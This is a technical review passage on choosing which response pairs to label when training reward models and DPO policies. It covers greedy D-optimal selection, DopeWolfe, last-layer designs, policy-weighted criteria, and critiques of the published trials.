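### Speed and accuracy of greedy selection

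An earlier paper from the same group, *Experimental Design Under the Bradley-Terry Model* (2018), compared four criteria for choosing pairs. Guo and colleagues report that mutual information, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights, was the most accurate but took far too long to compute. D-optimality was a close second. The 2018 paper scored every pair from scratch, which limited its experiments to 10,000 comparisons.

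The faster methods from 2019 can handle much larger pools. With 15,000 artificial items, 400 features and 112 million pairs, the original algorithm would have taken over ten days, while a lazy version that transforms the items and measures distances took less than an hour. On 3,000 retinal images with 143 features, the original algorithm took about 14,000 seconds to select 200 of 4.5 million pairs, and the best lazy version was about 100 times faster. Lazy selection helps less when there are only 10 to 30 features, because each new label then changes the scores of most pairs.

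Guo and colleagues also tested whether the selected pairs led to better predictions. They fitted models to a few yes-or-no judgements together with the selected comparisons and used four datasets based on human judgements:

| Dataset | Items and features | D-optimal selection against random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal images, compared by five experts | 100 images, 156 features | Better at every batch size |
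| Sushi, from customers' rankings | 100 kinds, 20 features | Better, and the best of all methods tested |
| Netflix film ratings | 833 to 1,198 films per user, 30 features | Better, and the best of all methods tested |
| CAMRa film ratings | 896 to 3,300 films per user, 10 features | Better only below 100 comparisons |

The CAMRa result fits the theory, since 100 random comparisons already give ten labels per feature. The gains do not depend on the Bradley-Terry model being exactly right, because the judgements were not simulated from it. But most of the comparisons in the last two datasets come from users' ratings of individual films, and these comparisons may differ from ones users would make directly.

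Selecting the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes was fast but less accurate than D-optimal selection. This rule scores each pair separately, so it cannot avoid near-duplicates. A criterion that used estimated outcome variances to minimise average prediction variance sometimes did better than D-optimality, but it took at least 100 times as long as the slow version of greedy D-optimal selection.

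### Randomised Frank-Wolfe for rankings

The pool grows much faster if annotators rank several responses at once. A hundred responses form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, but about 17 trillion sets of ten. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) extends the linear design of Mukherjee and colleagues to pools of this size. Its algorithm, DopeWolfe, follows the Frank-Wolfe steps but looks for the best set only within a random sample of candidates, up to 100,000 in the largest experiments.

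The algorithm first computes $x^\top V^{-1}x$ for every pair of responses, where $V$ is the matrix without outcome variances, plus a small ridge. The score of a set is the sum over the pairs it contains, so scoring a set of ten responses only requires adding 45 stored numbers. With low-rank versions of the determinant lemma and the Sherman-Morrison formula, the step-size search and the inverse update take little computation. If annotators only compare pairs, sampling saves almost no computation in this version, because the algorithm has already scored every pair.

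Thekumparampil and colleagues prove that the expected error falls below $\varepsilon$ after a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ times the ratio of the pool size to the sample size. For sets of ten this ratio is about 170 million, so the bound is useless for planning a computation. They assume in the proof that a step makes no progress unless the sample includes the best set in the pool. In practice a good set is almost as useful as the best one, and the experiments showed no such slowdown.

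Thekumparampil and colleagues tested DopeWolfe on three question-answering datasets. From BEIR-COVID and TREC-DL they took one question each, with 100 possible answers. From Nectar they took 30,000 questions with seven answers each, which gives 630,000 pairs. They reduced the text embeddings to 100 features, simulated the annotators' choices from a Plackett-Luce model with random weights, and averaged the results over 100 runs. With budgets of 100 to 1,000 pairs or sets of three, DopeWolfe misordered fewer pairs of answers than uniform sampling on all three datasets. It also beat two clustering methods wherever they could run, but one failed on Nectar because it needed 2 terabytes of memory for pairs and 8 for sets of three. They describe the reduction in labels on Nectar as an order of magnitude.

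DopeWolfe also beat uniform sampling when the answers came from the actual rankings in BEIR-COVID and TREC-DL, with 1,024-dimensional embeddings and sets of up to ten. These rankings are fixed, so asking the same question twice gives the same answer. The test shows that the design works without simulated preferences, but not how well it works when annotators disagree.

On the 161,700 sets of three from BEIR-COVID, 1,000 steps took 27 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. About 100 steps, or less than three minutes, usually gave similar results.

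## Selecting pairs for a neural reward model

The designs described so far require a feature vector for every response before labeling begins. A neural reward model learns its features from the labels, so the features change each time the developer retrains it. Shen and colleagues therefore design for the network's last layer only and recompute the design after every round of training.

### The last hidden layer as the features

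Their reward model starts from an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a prompt and response. A small network with three hidden layers of 64 units each processes the embedding, and the reward is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs:

$$r(a) = \theta^\top \phi_\gamma(a).$$

Here $\gamma$ holds the weights of the hidden layers, $\phi_\gamma(a)$ the 64 outputs for response $a$, and $\theta$ the 64 final weights. With $\gamma$ fixed, this is the linear model of the earlier sections. The feature difference of a pair is $x = \phi_\gamma(a) - \phi_\gamma(b)$, and the current network's predictions supply the outcome variances. Each round then has four steps:

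1. Draw new prompts and form candidate pairs from their responses.
2. Compute the features and win probabilities with the latest network.
3. Select a batch that gives a large information matrix for $\theta$, and send it to annotators.
4. Retrain all the layers on all the labels so far.

This treats the hidden layers as known while choosing pairs, although step 4 re-estimates them. The Fisher information of the whole network has the same form as before, with the features replaced by the gradient of the reward with respect to every weight. The last-layer matrix is one block of that larger matrix, and inverting it alone gives the variance that $\theta$ would have if the hidden layers were known, which is usually too small. But the full matrix is unwieldy. With the 3,072-number embeddings that Liu and colleagues used with Gemma 7B, the network has about 205,000 weights, so the full matrix would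 have 42 billion entries, compared with 4,096 for the last-layer matrix.

Poor features are a more serious problem. If the network still produces nearly the same features for accurate and inaccurate responses after the first few hundred labels, pairs that differ in accuracy have an $x$ close to zero. The design gives their labels almost no value, even though training on them could help the hidden layers represent accuracy. Uniform random pairing would still include some of these pairs. A developer can guard against this problem by choosing the first batch at random or by reserving part of every batch for random pairs.

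Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on informative embeddings. They conjecture that it works because the embeddings of large language models are already close to linear features, which would leave the hidden layers little to learn. Their experiments keep the language model fixed. Fine-tuning it along with the reward layer would make the features change more from round to round.

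### Scoring a batch

For a batch $C$, the D-optimal score is the determinant of the batch's own information,

$$\det\Big(\sum_{k\in C} \hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)\,x_k x_k^\top\Big),$$

where $\hat p_k$ is the predicted win probability. A past-aware version adds the information from all earlier labels before taking the determinant. Since retraining changes the features, the developer has to recompute that earlier information in every round.

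Suppose that past labels carry 100 units of information about one feature and 1 unit about another, and that the next batch can add 40 units in any proportion. The plain score is highest with 20 units on each feature, which brings the totals to 120 and 21 and the determinant to 2,520. The past-aware score is highest with all 40 units on the second feature, which gives totals of 100 and 41 and a determinant of 4,100. Both scores select the same batch if the past labels have the same balance as the best new batch.

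Finding the best batch exactly is a combinatorial problem, so Shen and colleagues use a first-order approximation. Give every pair in the pool a weight $w_k$ of 1 if it is in the batch and 0 if it is not, treat the weights as continuous, and expand the determinant around the point where all the weights are 1. The derivative with respect to one weight is

$$\frac{\partial \det M}{\partial w_k} = \det M_{\text{pool}}\;\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)\,x_k^\top M_{\text{pool}}^{-1}x_k ,$$

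where $M_{\text{pool}}$ is the total information of the whole pool. The batch consists of the pairs with the largest derivatives. Apart from a constant, the derivative is the pair's sensitivity under uniform random pairing, which Frank-Wolfe would compute in its first step from uniform weights. Frank-Wolfe then shifts some weight and recomputes, whereas the shortcut fills the entire batch from the first ranking.

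The shortcut is fast but can choose an unbalanced batch. Suppose that in a pool of 20,000 evenly matched pairs, 19,000 differ by 1 in only the first feature and 1,000 differ by 1 in only the second. Each common pair scores 1/19,000 and each rare pair scores 1/1,000, so a batch of 500 contains only rare pairs and its information matrix has a determinant of zero. The D-optimal batch has 250 of each. Counting past labels does not help much. If the next pool has the same composition, the scores become 1/19,000 and 1/1,500, and the second batch also contains only rare pairs.

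Shen and colleagues also describe a random version, which draws pairs with probabilities proportional to their scores. In this example, it draws about half the batch from each kind, which is close to the optimum. Drawing in proportion to the sensitivities amounts to one step of the multiplicative algorithm. Greedy selection with updated scores would also work. With 64 features, choosing 500 pairs out of 20,000 this way takes a manageable 0.6 billion operations or so.

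### D-optimality as information gain

There is also a Bayesian reason to maximise the determinant. Suppose that the posterior distribution of $\theta$ after the past labels is approximately normal with covariance $H^{-1}$, where $H$ is the information so far, including the prior. The entropy of a $d$-dimensional normal distribution, which measures how uncertain $\theta$ is, equals

$$\tfrac12\log\det H^{-1} + \tfrac d2\log(2\pi e).$$

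A batch with information $I_C$ changes the covariance to $(H+I_C)^{-1}$. The constants cancel, and the entropy falls by

$$\tfrac12\log\frac{\det(H+I_C)}{\det H}.$$

The past-aware D-optimal batch maximises this reduction. Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) has the same aim and selects the pairs whose labels have the highest mutual information with the model's parameters, which is the expected reduction in the parameters' entropy.

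For a single pair, the normal approximation gives a gain of $\tfrac12\log(1+p(1-p)v)$, where $v = x^\top H^{-1}x$ is the current variance of the reward difference. When $v$ is small, both this gain and the exact mutual information are close to $\tfrac12 p(1-p)v$. The approximation fails when $v$ is large. A yes-or-no label can provide at most $\log 2$, or one bit, but for an even pair the formula gives more than that when the standard deviation of the reward difference is above about 3.5. The two criteria are therefore most likely to disagree in the first rounds, when the network is least certain.

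BatchBALD, which extends BALD to whole batches, requires a Bayesian network that represents uncertainty in its weights. The last-layer design instead uses single best estimates of the hidden-layer weights. Shen and colleagues compare this to empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from the data, and suggest it may explain why their method was more stable than BatchBALD.

### The comparison with other rules

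Shen and colleagues compared eight rules, counting the two D-optimal versions separately. They first tested them on a small example in which responses were points in the plane. The true reward was the log density of a mixture of two normal distributions, and the reward model had 16 units per hidden layer. In each of four rounds, every rule chose 200 comparisons among 1,000 random points.

| Rule | What it looks for | Pairs it chose in the plane |
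|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | Largest determinant of the information matrix | Diverse, with many points compared to the same anchor |
| Determinant without outcome variance | Largest determinant of the sum of $xx^\top$ | Diverse, much like coreset |
| Coreset | A small set that gives nearly the same fitted model as the full set | Diverse, but not always similar in reward |
| Entropy | Predicted probabilities closest to 0.5 | Similar in reward, much like random pairs |
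| Maximum difference | Largest predicted reward difference | Extreme points against many others |
| BatchBALD | Highest mutual information with the parameters | Diverse, without a clear pattern |

The other two rules are the past-aware version of D-optimality and uniform random pairing.

The main experiments used embeddings from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3-8B on Anthropic's harmless and helpful datasets. The training data had 40,000 prompts with ten responses each. In every round, Shen and colleagues drew 500 prompts, which give 22,500 same-prompt pairs, and applied each rule to a random 20,000 of them to select a batch of 125, 250, 500 or 1,000 pairs. Openly available reward models, called golden reward models in the paper, replaced human annotators.

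After each round, Shen and colleagues tested the new reward model on 2,000 other prompts with 500 responses each. They measured Spearman's rank correlation between the learned and golden rewards within each prompt, which is 1 if the two orderings are identical. They also measured the best-of-500 reward, which is the golden reward of the response that the learned model ranked first. They repeated every experiment with five random seeds.

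Both D-optimal versions did better than the other six rules on both measures, and their results varied less between seeds. Several of the other rules made training unstable. Using 1,000 prompts per round instead of 500, or 128 hidden units instead of 64, made little difference. Shen and colleagues present the results as learning curves and do not state how many labels the designs saved, so the results cannot be compared with the efficiencies calculated in earlier sections. They released the code and embeddings with the conference version, *Active Reward Modeling* (2025).

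#### Smaller batches

For the D-optimal rules, smaller batches gave better and more stable results. The other rules showed no clear trend. Shen and colleagues recommend small batches with frequent retraining. Retraining takes only a few minutes for 10,000 labels because the network is small.

Frequent retraining may not be the only cause. Each round has 20,000 new candidate pairs, so a batch of 125 uses one pair in 160 and a batch of 1,000 uses one in 20. With small batches, a selection rule can therefore be eight times as selective for the same total number of labels. A developer with one fixed pool would not get this advantage. An experiment would have to keep the number of candidates per label constant to separate the two effects.

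#### Pairs from different prompts

In a second set of experiments, the rules could also select pairs of responses to different prompts. The 5,000 responses in a round form about 12.5 million pairs (the paper's figure of 25 million counts each pair in both orders), and each rule again chose from a random 20,000. Cross-prompt pairs improved learning in most cases and for every rule, and the D-optimal rules remained the best.

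Entropy sampling improved the most, probably because it was no longer limited to pairs of near-identical responses. Two responses to different prompts can have the same predicted reward but very different features.

A golden reward model scores every response on one scale, so it can easily compare an answer about cooking with an answer about tax. People may have no such common scale. Shen and colleagues point out that cross-prompt labels make sense only if one reward function underlies all the comparisons, and that what a developer learns about one prompt may not transfer to another if the function changes abruptly between prompts. Their experiments guarantee a single reward function by using a golden model, so the results show the best that cross-prompt pairs could achieve.

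### Simulated and human labels

In the two-dimensional example, Shen and colleagues drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model, but the rewards are so spread out that most labels are nearly certain. The points (0, 0) and (1, 1), for example, differ in reward by about 15. For the language-model experiments, they used golden reward models as annotators but did not specify how they turned a pair of scores into a label. They may have always picked the response with the higher score, or they may have picked the winner at random with the Bradley-Terry probability.

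If the response with the higher score always won, even labels on nearly tied pairs would be correct. Human annotators often agree with one another on only 60% to 75% of pairs. If 60% of people prefer one response, a developer needs about 65 labels for the majority to favour that response 95% of the time, but only three if 90% of people prefer it. Error-free labels would therefore most help rules that favour close pairs, including the D-optimal ones, and part of their advantage could disappear with human annotators.

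If the labels were instead drawn from a Bradley-Terry model, the design's modeling assumption would be correct. The noise would then depend on the scale of the golden rewards, because multiplying them all by ten would make most labels nearly certain. With either method, a single reward model replaces many people who differ in taste and attention.

Language models that judge responses also make systematic errors, which a design can amplify. A judge may favour long answers in some pairs and short ones in others, so that the errors roughly cancel in a random sample. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows that active selection changes the mix of pairs and can stop the errors from cancelling. Comparing the judge's labels with people's on random pairs may therefore miss the problem.

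### Tests published in 2026

Zhao and Jun provide a partial check using Anthropic's data, where each pair had one fixed human label, so the noise was real. D-optimal selection did well early and then improved slowly. Entropy sampling started slowly but eventually came close to Zhao and Jun's own rule, the most accurate in the test. This pattern suggests starting with D-optimal batches and moving towards close pairs once the main directions are well estimated. But Zhao and Jun trained only a linear layer on fixed features, so their test does not show how a design performs when the features change.

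The quality of the uncertainty estimates may determine whether active selection works. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares active and random queries for five ways of approximating the posterior of a neural reward model, using the area under the log-likelihood learning curve. Active queries were significantly better than random ones with an ensemble of networks, a sampling method called LLMCMC, and a Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the best estimate. They were not significantly better with dropout, which switches off random units to imitate uncertainty, or with the paper's own method, PreferenceEKF, which needs much less computing time than LLMCMC. The Laplace result is encouraging for D-optimality, which relies on the same normal approximation.

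In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models with DPO on newly generated responses and found that active selection gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairing. It also made each round of selection and training take about 20 times as long. Their active rule chose prompts by entropy and then pairs by the largest difference in implied reward, much like the maximum-difference rule that Shen and colleagues found inferior. The result is evidence against that rule, but it does not show whether a D-optimal design would have done better.

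### Personalising an image generator

A developer can also design the responses, as in the factorial experiments, instead of choosing from existing ones. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd et al., 2026, expanded from a 2025 workshop paper) does this for a text-to-image model that has to learn one user's taste. Its method, ED-PBRL, builds four prompts word by word. After each of six steps, the user sees an image for each partial prompt and picks the best of the four. The reward is linear in fixed features from CLIP, a model that represents text and images in the same space.

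For a choice among $K$ options with features $\phi_q$ and choice probabilities $p_q$, the information is

$$\sum_{q} p_q\,\phi_q\phi_q^\top - \bar\phi\,\bar\phi^\top, \qquad \bar\phi = \sum_q p_q\,\phi_q ,$$

the covariance matrix of the features under the choice probabilities. With two options this reduces to $p(1-p)xx^\top$. Since nothing is known about the user at the start, Schacht and colleagues set every probability to $1/K$, which corresponds to the equal-rewards assumption of a linear design. They also describe an adaptive version that updates the probabilities after each batch.

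The method optimises how often each word appears at each position. This involves far fewer variables than assigning a weight to each possible prompt, because the number of prompts grows exponentially with their length. The problem remains convex, and Frank-Wolfe solves it. Each step is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which the reward for a word is how much using it more often would improve the criterion.

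Schacht and colleagues first simulated users with known tastes, such as a preference for warm colours and bright sunshine. ED-PBRL needed fewer queries than random prompts to recover these preferences. They then had GPT-4.1-mini act as the user for ten styles, including noir, watercolour and cyberpunk, and trained on 10 to 50 episodes of six choices each. On new choices, the fitted model predicted the selected image about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This accuracy held even with few training episodes, whereas accuracy with random prompts fell. No human users took part, and a language model told to prefer one style is probably more consistent than a person.

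### The missing A-criterion

ED-PBRL's main experiments minimise $\operatorname{tr}(V M^{-1})$, where $V$ comes from the embeddings of the basic prompts that the user might want to personalise. This is a weighted A-criterion, which is rarely used in trials with a generative model. Shen and colleagues compare eight rules, and Zhao and Jun use five baselines, but none of these is A-optimal. Liu and colleagues describe the A-criterion but build their method on D-optimality.

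Ordinary A-optimality depends on the scale of the features, which retraining can change without changing any reward. This is a better reason to avoid it than computation, which does not explain the gap because the D-optimal shortcut also needs the inverse of the information matrix.

A weighted criterion avoids this if $W$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the pairs that the reward model will have to judge. The first-order score of a pair is then

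$$\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)\;x_k^\top M_{\text{pool}}^{-1}\,W\,M_{\text{pool}}^{-1}x_k .$$

If those pairs resemble the pool and the predicted probabilities are all close to 0.5, $W$ is approximately proportional to $M_{\text{pool}}$. One factor of the inverse then cancels, and the score ranks the pairs in the same order as the D-optimal score. The shortcut would therefore select the same batch under both criteria, even where their exact optima differ. A useful comparison of the criteria would need greedy selection or a full optimisation, and preferably a pool that differs from the pairs the model will judge later. Schacht and colleagues compare their weighted design with random queries but not with a D-optimal design, so their results cannot show which criterion is better.

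## Selecting pairs for the policy that will be trained

A weighted criterion requires a list of the reward differences that matter. If the goal is a better language model, that list depends on the responses the model will give after training. An imprecise reward estimate for a response that the trained model almost never gives usually does little harm. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) turns this observation into a design criterion, starting from the objective that training maximises.

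### The training objective and DPO

A policy is a language model viewed as a rule that assigns each possible response $a$ to a prompt a probability $\pi(a)$. Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_0$, usually a model fine-tuned on demonstrations, and seeks the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb E_{\text{prompts}}\Big[\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\Big].$$

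The first term is the average reward. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence in the second is the average of $\log(\pi(a)/\pi_0(a))$ over responses drawn from $\pi$, and it grows as the policy moves away from the reference. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best policy has a closed form,

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. A small $\beta$ makes the policy very sensitive to rewards. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies a response's odds against another by 2.7, and an advantage of 1 multiplies them by 22,000.

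DPO inverts this formula. Solving for the reward gives $r(a) = \beta\log(\pi^*(a)/\pi_0(a)) + \beta\log Z$, and the term with $Z$ cancels when two responses answer the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry probability then depends only on the policy:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_0(b)}\right).$$

DPO picks the policy that makes the observed labels most probable. The quantity $\beta\log(\pi(a)/\pi_0(a))$ is the policy's implicit reward.

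Suppose the policy is log-linear, with $\pi_\theta(a)$ proportional to $e^{\theta^\top\phi(a)}$. The implicit reward difference is $\beta(\theta^\top x - b_0)$, where $x$ is the feature difference and $b_0$ is the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference policy. DPO is therefore logistic regression with a known offset, and one label carries information $\beta^2p(1-p)\,xx^\top$ about $\theta$.

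### From policy value to a design criterion

The derivation by Han and colleagues has three steps. They begin by expressing the value that a policy loses through errors in $\theta$. Substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ into $J$ gives an exact result for any policy:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb E_{\text{prompts}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\big].$$

The divergence is zero at $\pi^*$ and positive elsewhere, so for small errors it is a quadratic form:

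$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_\theta) \approx \frac{\beta}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^\top I\,(\theta-\theta^*), \qquad I = \mathbb E_{\text{prompts}}\big[\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi^*}\phi(a)\big].$$

The matrix $I$ is the policy's Fisher information, which measures how strongly its probabilities respond to changes in $\theta$. The loss also equals the variance of the reward error over responses drawn from $\pi^*$, divided by $2\beta$, so an error shared by all responses to a prompt does not affect the loss.

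Han and colleagues extend this approximation to upper and lower bounds that hold for every $\theta$ in a bounded set. Their proof assumes the curvature of the loss is $\beta I(\theta)$ everywhere, which is true in general only at $\theta^*$. For log-linear policies the bounds still hold, because the loss is exactly $\beta/2$ times a weighted average of the quadratic forms along the line between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$.

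The second step bounds the error of DPO. Let $g$ be a pair's sensitivity, the gradient of its implicit reward difference with respect to $\theta$, which is $\beta x$ for a log-linear policy. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $gg^\top$ over the design. The gradient of the DPO loss at $\theta^*$ is random because the labels are, and its covariance is at most about $\Sigma/(4n)$, since no outcome variance exceeds 1/4. The curvature of the DPO loss is at least a constant times $\Sigma$. Together these limit the covariance of the estimate to a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}/n$, so with enough labels and with high probability

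$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{C}{n}\operatorname{tr}(I\,\Sigma^{-1}).$$

For neural policies, the curvature has an extra term and the loss can have several minima, so Han and colleagues assume a unique minimum and prove the curvature bound only near it.

The last step shows that no other way of fitting the policy can do much better. The van Trees inequality gives a lower bound on the average error of any estimator when the true parameter is drawn from a prior distribution. Since the information in $n$ labels is at most $n\Sigma/4$, the average loss is at least a constant times the prior average of $\operatorname{tr}(I\,\Sigma^{-1})/n$. The same trace appears in both bounds, so Han and colleagues choose the design that minimises it. The trace is a weighted A-criterion whose weights come from the policy.

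### The size of the constants

The bounds match only up to constants. With eight responses per prompt and policy logits between −2 and 2, the constants from the first step alone separate the bounds by a factor of at least 36 billion. The bounds therefore show how the loss scales with the design and the number of labels, but they cannot show that one design beats another by a factor of two.

Han and colleagues also replace each pair's outcome variance, $p(1-p)$, with a constant, using 1/4 in one place and the smallest possible value in another. The resulting factor in the upper bound is 4 if all pairs are evenly matched and about 800 if the largest possible reward difference is 4. Since $\Sigma$ contains no outcome variances, the method is a linear design with policy weights.

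A developer with estimates of the outcome variances can put them back. For a log-linear policy and large $n$, the expected loss is approximately

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(I\,M^{-1})}{2\beta n},$$

where $M$ is the information matrix from the earlier sections, with the $p(1-p)$ factors included.

### Likely and unlikely responses

For separate responses to a single prompt, the trace becomes a sum over pairs,

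$$\operatorname{tr}(I\,M^{+}) = \sum_{i<j}\pi^*_i\,\pi^*_j\,R_{ij},$$

where $R_{ij}$ is the effective resistance, or $n$ times the variance of the estimated reward difference. Each difference counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' probabilities.

Take ten responses with equal rewards, so that the best policy is the reference itself. Two responses have a probability of 45% each, and the other eight have 1.25% each. Uniform random pairing is D-optimal here, but it is far from the best design for the policy:

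| Design | Labels on the two likely responses | Labels on one likely and one unlikely | Labels on two unlikely | Efficiency for the policy | D-efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random pairing | 2% | 36% | 62% | 0.53 | 1 |
| Responses drawn by their probability | 74% | 25% | 1% | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Best for the policy | 28% | 45% | 27% | 1 | 0.79 |

Drawing responses in proportion to their probability is worse than pairing them uniformly, even though it seems to follow from the criterion. It leaves so few labels for unlikely responses that their large variances outweigh their small probabilities. The best design gives these responses a more than proportional share of the labels, because each response adds roughly its probability divided by its number of labels to the loss, and the sum is smallest when the number of labels is proportional to the square root of the probability.

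The quadratic approximation also understates the loss from overrating an unlikely response. Suppose the best policy gives a response 1% probability and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the response's fitted reward is 0.5 too high, the trained policy gives it 60% probability. The loss in value is then 0.21, about 17 times the quadratic prediction, compared with 0.001 if the fitted reward is 0.5 too low. The approximation is accurate only when reward errors are well below $\beta$, and even a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 labels for a single pair of equally preferred responses. With fewer labels than this accuracy requires, a developer should give unlikely responses more labels than the criterion assigns, because overestimating their rewards can make the trained policy produce them often.

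### The reference model as a stand-in

The matrix $I$ depends on the best policy, which nobody knows before collecting labels. Han and colleagues compute it from the reference policy instead, reasoning that the KL penalty keeps the two close. They prove that this plug-in design has a criterion value within a constant factor of the optimum, where the constant depends on the distance between the two parameter vectors. When $\beta$ is small, that distance can be large, as the factor of 22,000 above shows.

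The paper's first synthetic test uses a fixed list of responses, a very uneven reference policy and true rewards that differ little. It compares the plug-in design, the design computed from the true $\theta^*$, uniform pairing, and drawing pairs by their probability under the reference policy. The first two lose almost the same small amount of value, and both clearly beat uniform pairing. Drawing by probability is worst and barely improves as the budget grows, as in the ten-response example. But the first two designs perform similarly largely because the test's small reward differences keep the best policy close to the reference.

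A second test uses a log-linear policy with prompts and features. The plug-in design again stays close to the one based on $\theta^*$, and uniform pairing does worse mainly at small budgets. The paper plots the results of both tests but does not state how many labels the design saves.

### Trials on language models

For real language models, Han and colleagues take each response's features from the last hidden layer of the reference model. They approximate the model's log-probabilities as a linear function of these features, estimate $I$ from this approximation, and minimise the trace with Frank-Wolfe.

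The first trial trains GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the reward. It covers two decisions:

- **Which prompts to label.** Each of 1,000 prompts has two responses, and the design selects 175 of these pairs. The baseline takes the first 175.
- **Which responses to compare.** Each of 175 prompts has eight responses, and the design selects one of the 28 pairs per prompt. The baseline takes the first two responses.

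Since the reference model draws the responses independently, taking the first two is equivalent to pairing them at random. Han and colleagues trained models at seven values of $\beta$, repeating the first experiment 30 times and the second 80 times. In both, the designed data gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence, though the paper shows this gain only in charts.

These budgets are far outside what the theory covers. GPT-2-large has 1,280 features, so even labeling all 1,000 candidate pairs would not identify every reward weight, and the design relies on a ridge term. The estimate of $I$ is also questionable when each prompt has eight sampled responses. A plain average over these samples would already reflect the reference policy's probabilities, but Han and colleagues also weight each response by its estimated probability, which gives likely responses too much weight.

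The second trial trains Pythia-2.8B on pairs chosen from a pool of 160,800 in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, all with existing human labels. The design selects 50% or 60% of the pool (80,400 or 96,480 pairs), and the baseline takes the same number from the start of the file. GPT-4.1 then compares each trained model's responses to 500 test prompts with the responses that annotators had preferred. The pairs selected by the design produced higher win rates at both budgets and all three sampling temperatures, though these results again appear only in a chart. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

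The baseline in this trial is weaker than a random sample. If the file is grouped by type, its first half has a different mix of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons than the whole pool, and any sample spread over the pool would have an advantage over it.

The budget of 80,400 labels is also too large to follow the optimal design closely. Han and colleagues reduced the features to 128, so some optimal design uses at most 8,256 pairs. They select each pair at most once, so about 90% of the labels would have to go to pairs outside such a design. The trial therefore tests a mixture of the optimal design and whatever small weights the algorithm leaves on the other pairs.

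Neither trial includes a D-optimal design or any other active method for comparison. The results support selecting pairs by their features over taking the first ones available, but they do not show that weighting by the policy improves on D-optimality.

### D-optimal designs for DPO

Other methods select data for DPO by criteria other than the policy's value. *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies D-optimality to the DPO loss. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses the gradients of the whole language model as features. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) selects prompts rather than pairs.

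| Method | What it selects | Language-model trial | Result against random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kveton and colleagues | Pairs that most increase the determinant, with outcome variance | About 2,000 to 4,000 of 5,000 pairs | No clear gain in accuracy |
| Lin and colleagues | Pairs whose gradients differ most from those already labelled | 50 of 3,000 new pairs per round | Higher average reward, with smaller gains for larger models |
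| Guo, Li and colleagues | Prompts whose predicted win probabilities vary most | Subsets of four datasets | Better on two benchmarks |

Kveton and colleagues treat the last layer of the policy as log-linear and greedily choose pairs to maximize the determinant of the sum of $\beta^2p(1-p)\,xx^\top$. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference and all implicit rewards are zero, so every predicted probability $p$ is 0.5. The outcome variance $p(1-p)$ therefore affects the selection only after labels have moved the policy. Their online version, ADPO, collects labels as it selects pairs. ADPO+ starts with labels for the whole pool and selects a subset to train on, which saves computing time but no annotation.

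They prove that the largest error in any pair's implicit reward difference falls like $d/\sqrt n$ for both versions, even if annotators label each pair only once. The proof assumes that the pool never runs short of informative pairs, and it treats all pairs alike, however unlikely their responses are under the trained policy.

In a test that matches the theory, Kveton and colleagues formed 65,536 pairs from 384-dimensional image features and simulated the labels. ADPO+ needed fewer than 8,192 pairs to match the maximum error of uniform selection with 32,768. This fourfold reduction does not apply to annotation, because ADPO+ had already used all 65,536 labels to estimate the outcome variances. ADPO's maximum error was never worse than that of uniform selection, and at larger budgets ADPO beat all the baselines on every measure.

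The advantage was smaller on Nectar, with the language models Llama-3.2 and Phi-3. ADPO+ had the best likelihood and the widest margin between preferred and rejected responses, while ADPO ranked in the top three of five methods at larger budgets. Accuracy showed no clear trend, which Kveton and colleagues attribute to the many responses of similar quality. The pool also had only 5,000 pairs, so any two selections of 4,096 share at least 3,192, and the methods trained on much the same data. All three measures use existing responses, so the trial does not test what the trained models write.

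### Gradients of the whole model

ActiveDPO replaces the fixed features with the gradient of the implicit reward with respect to the language model's weights, so the features change as the model learns. It selects pairs greedily with the same score as the practical version of APO, which leaves out outcome variance. Lin and colleagues derive the score from an error bound for very wide, fully connected networks and argue that it extends to transformers.

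The gradient of a model with billions of weights is too large to store for every response. Lin and colleagues therefore compute it only for LoRA, a small set of added weights, and use a random projection to reduce it to 8,192 dimensions. Fewer dimensions hurt performance, and more did not help. They also scale each gradient to unit norm, because the norm depends on the length of the response. Scaling improved results on one dataset and made little difference on the other. The paper is inconsistent about whether the unscaled score favours short or long responses.

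In each round, the current model generates three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and ActiveDPO selects 50 of the 3,000 resulting pairs. Lin and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on summarisation and long-form question answering. ActiveDPO gave a higher average reward than random selection, APO and a rule that picks pairs with large reward differences. On Llama-2, the reward-difference rule did worse than random selection. Oh and colleagues also found weak results for a similar rule.

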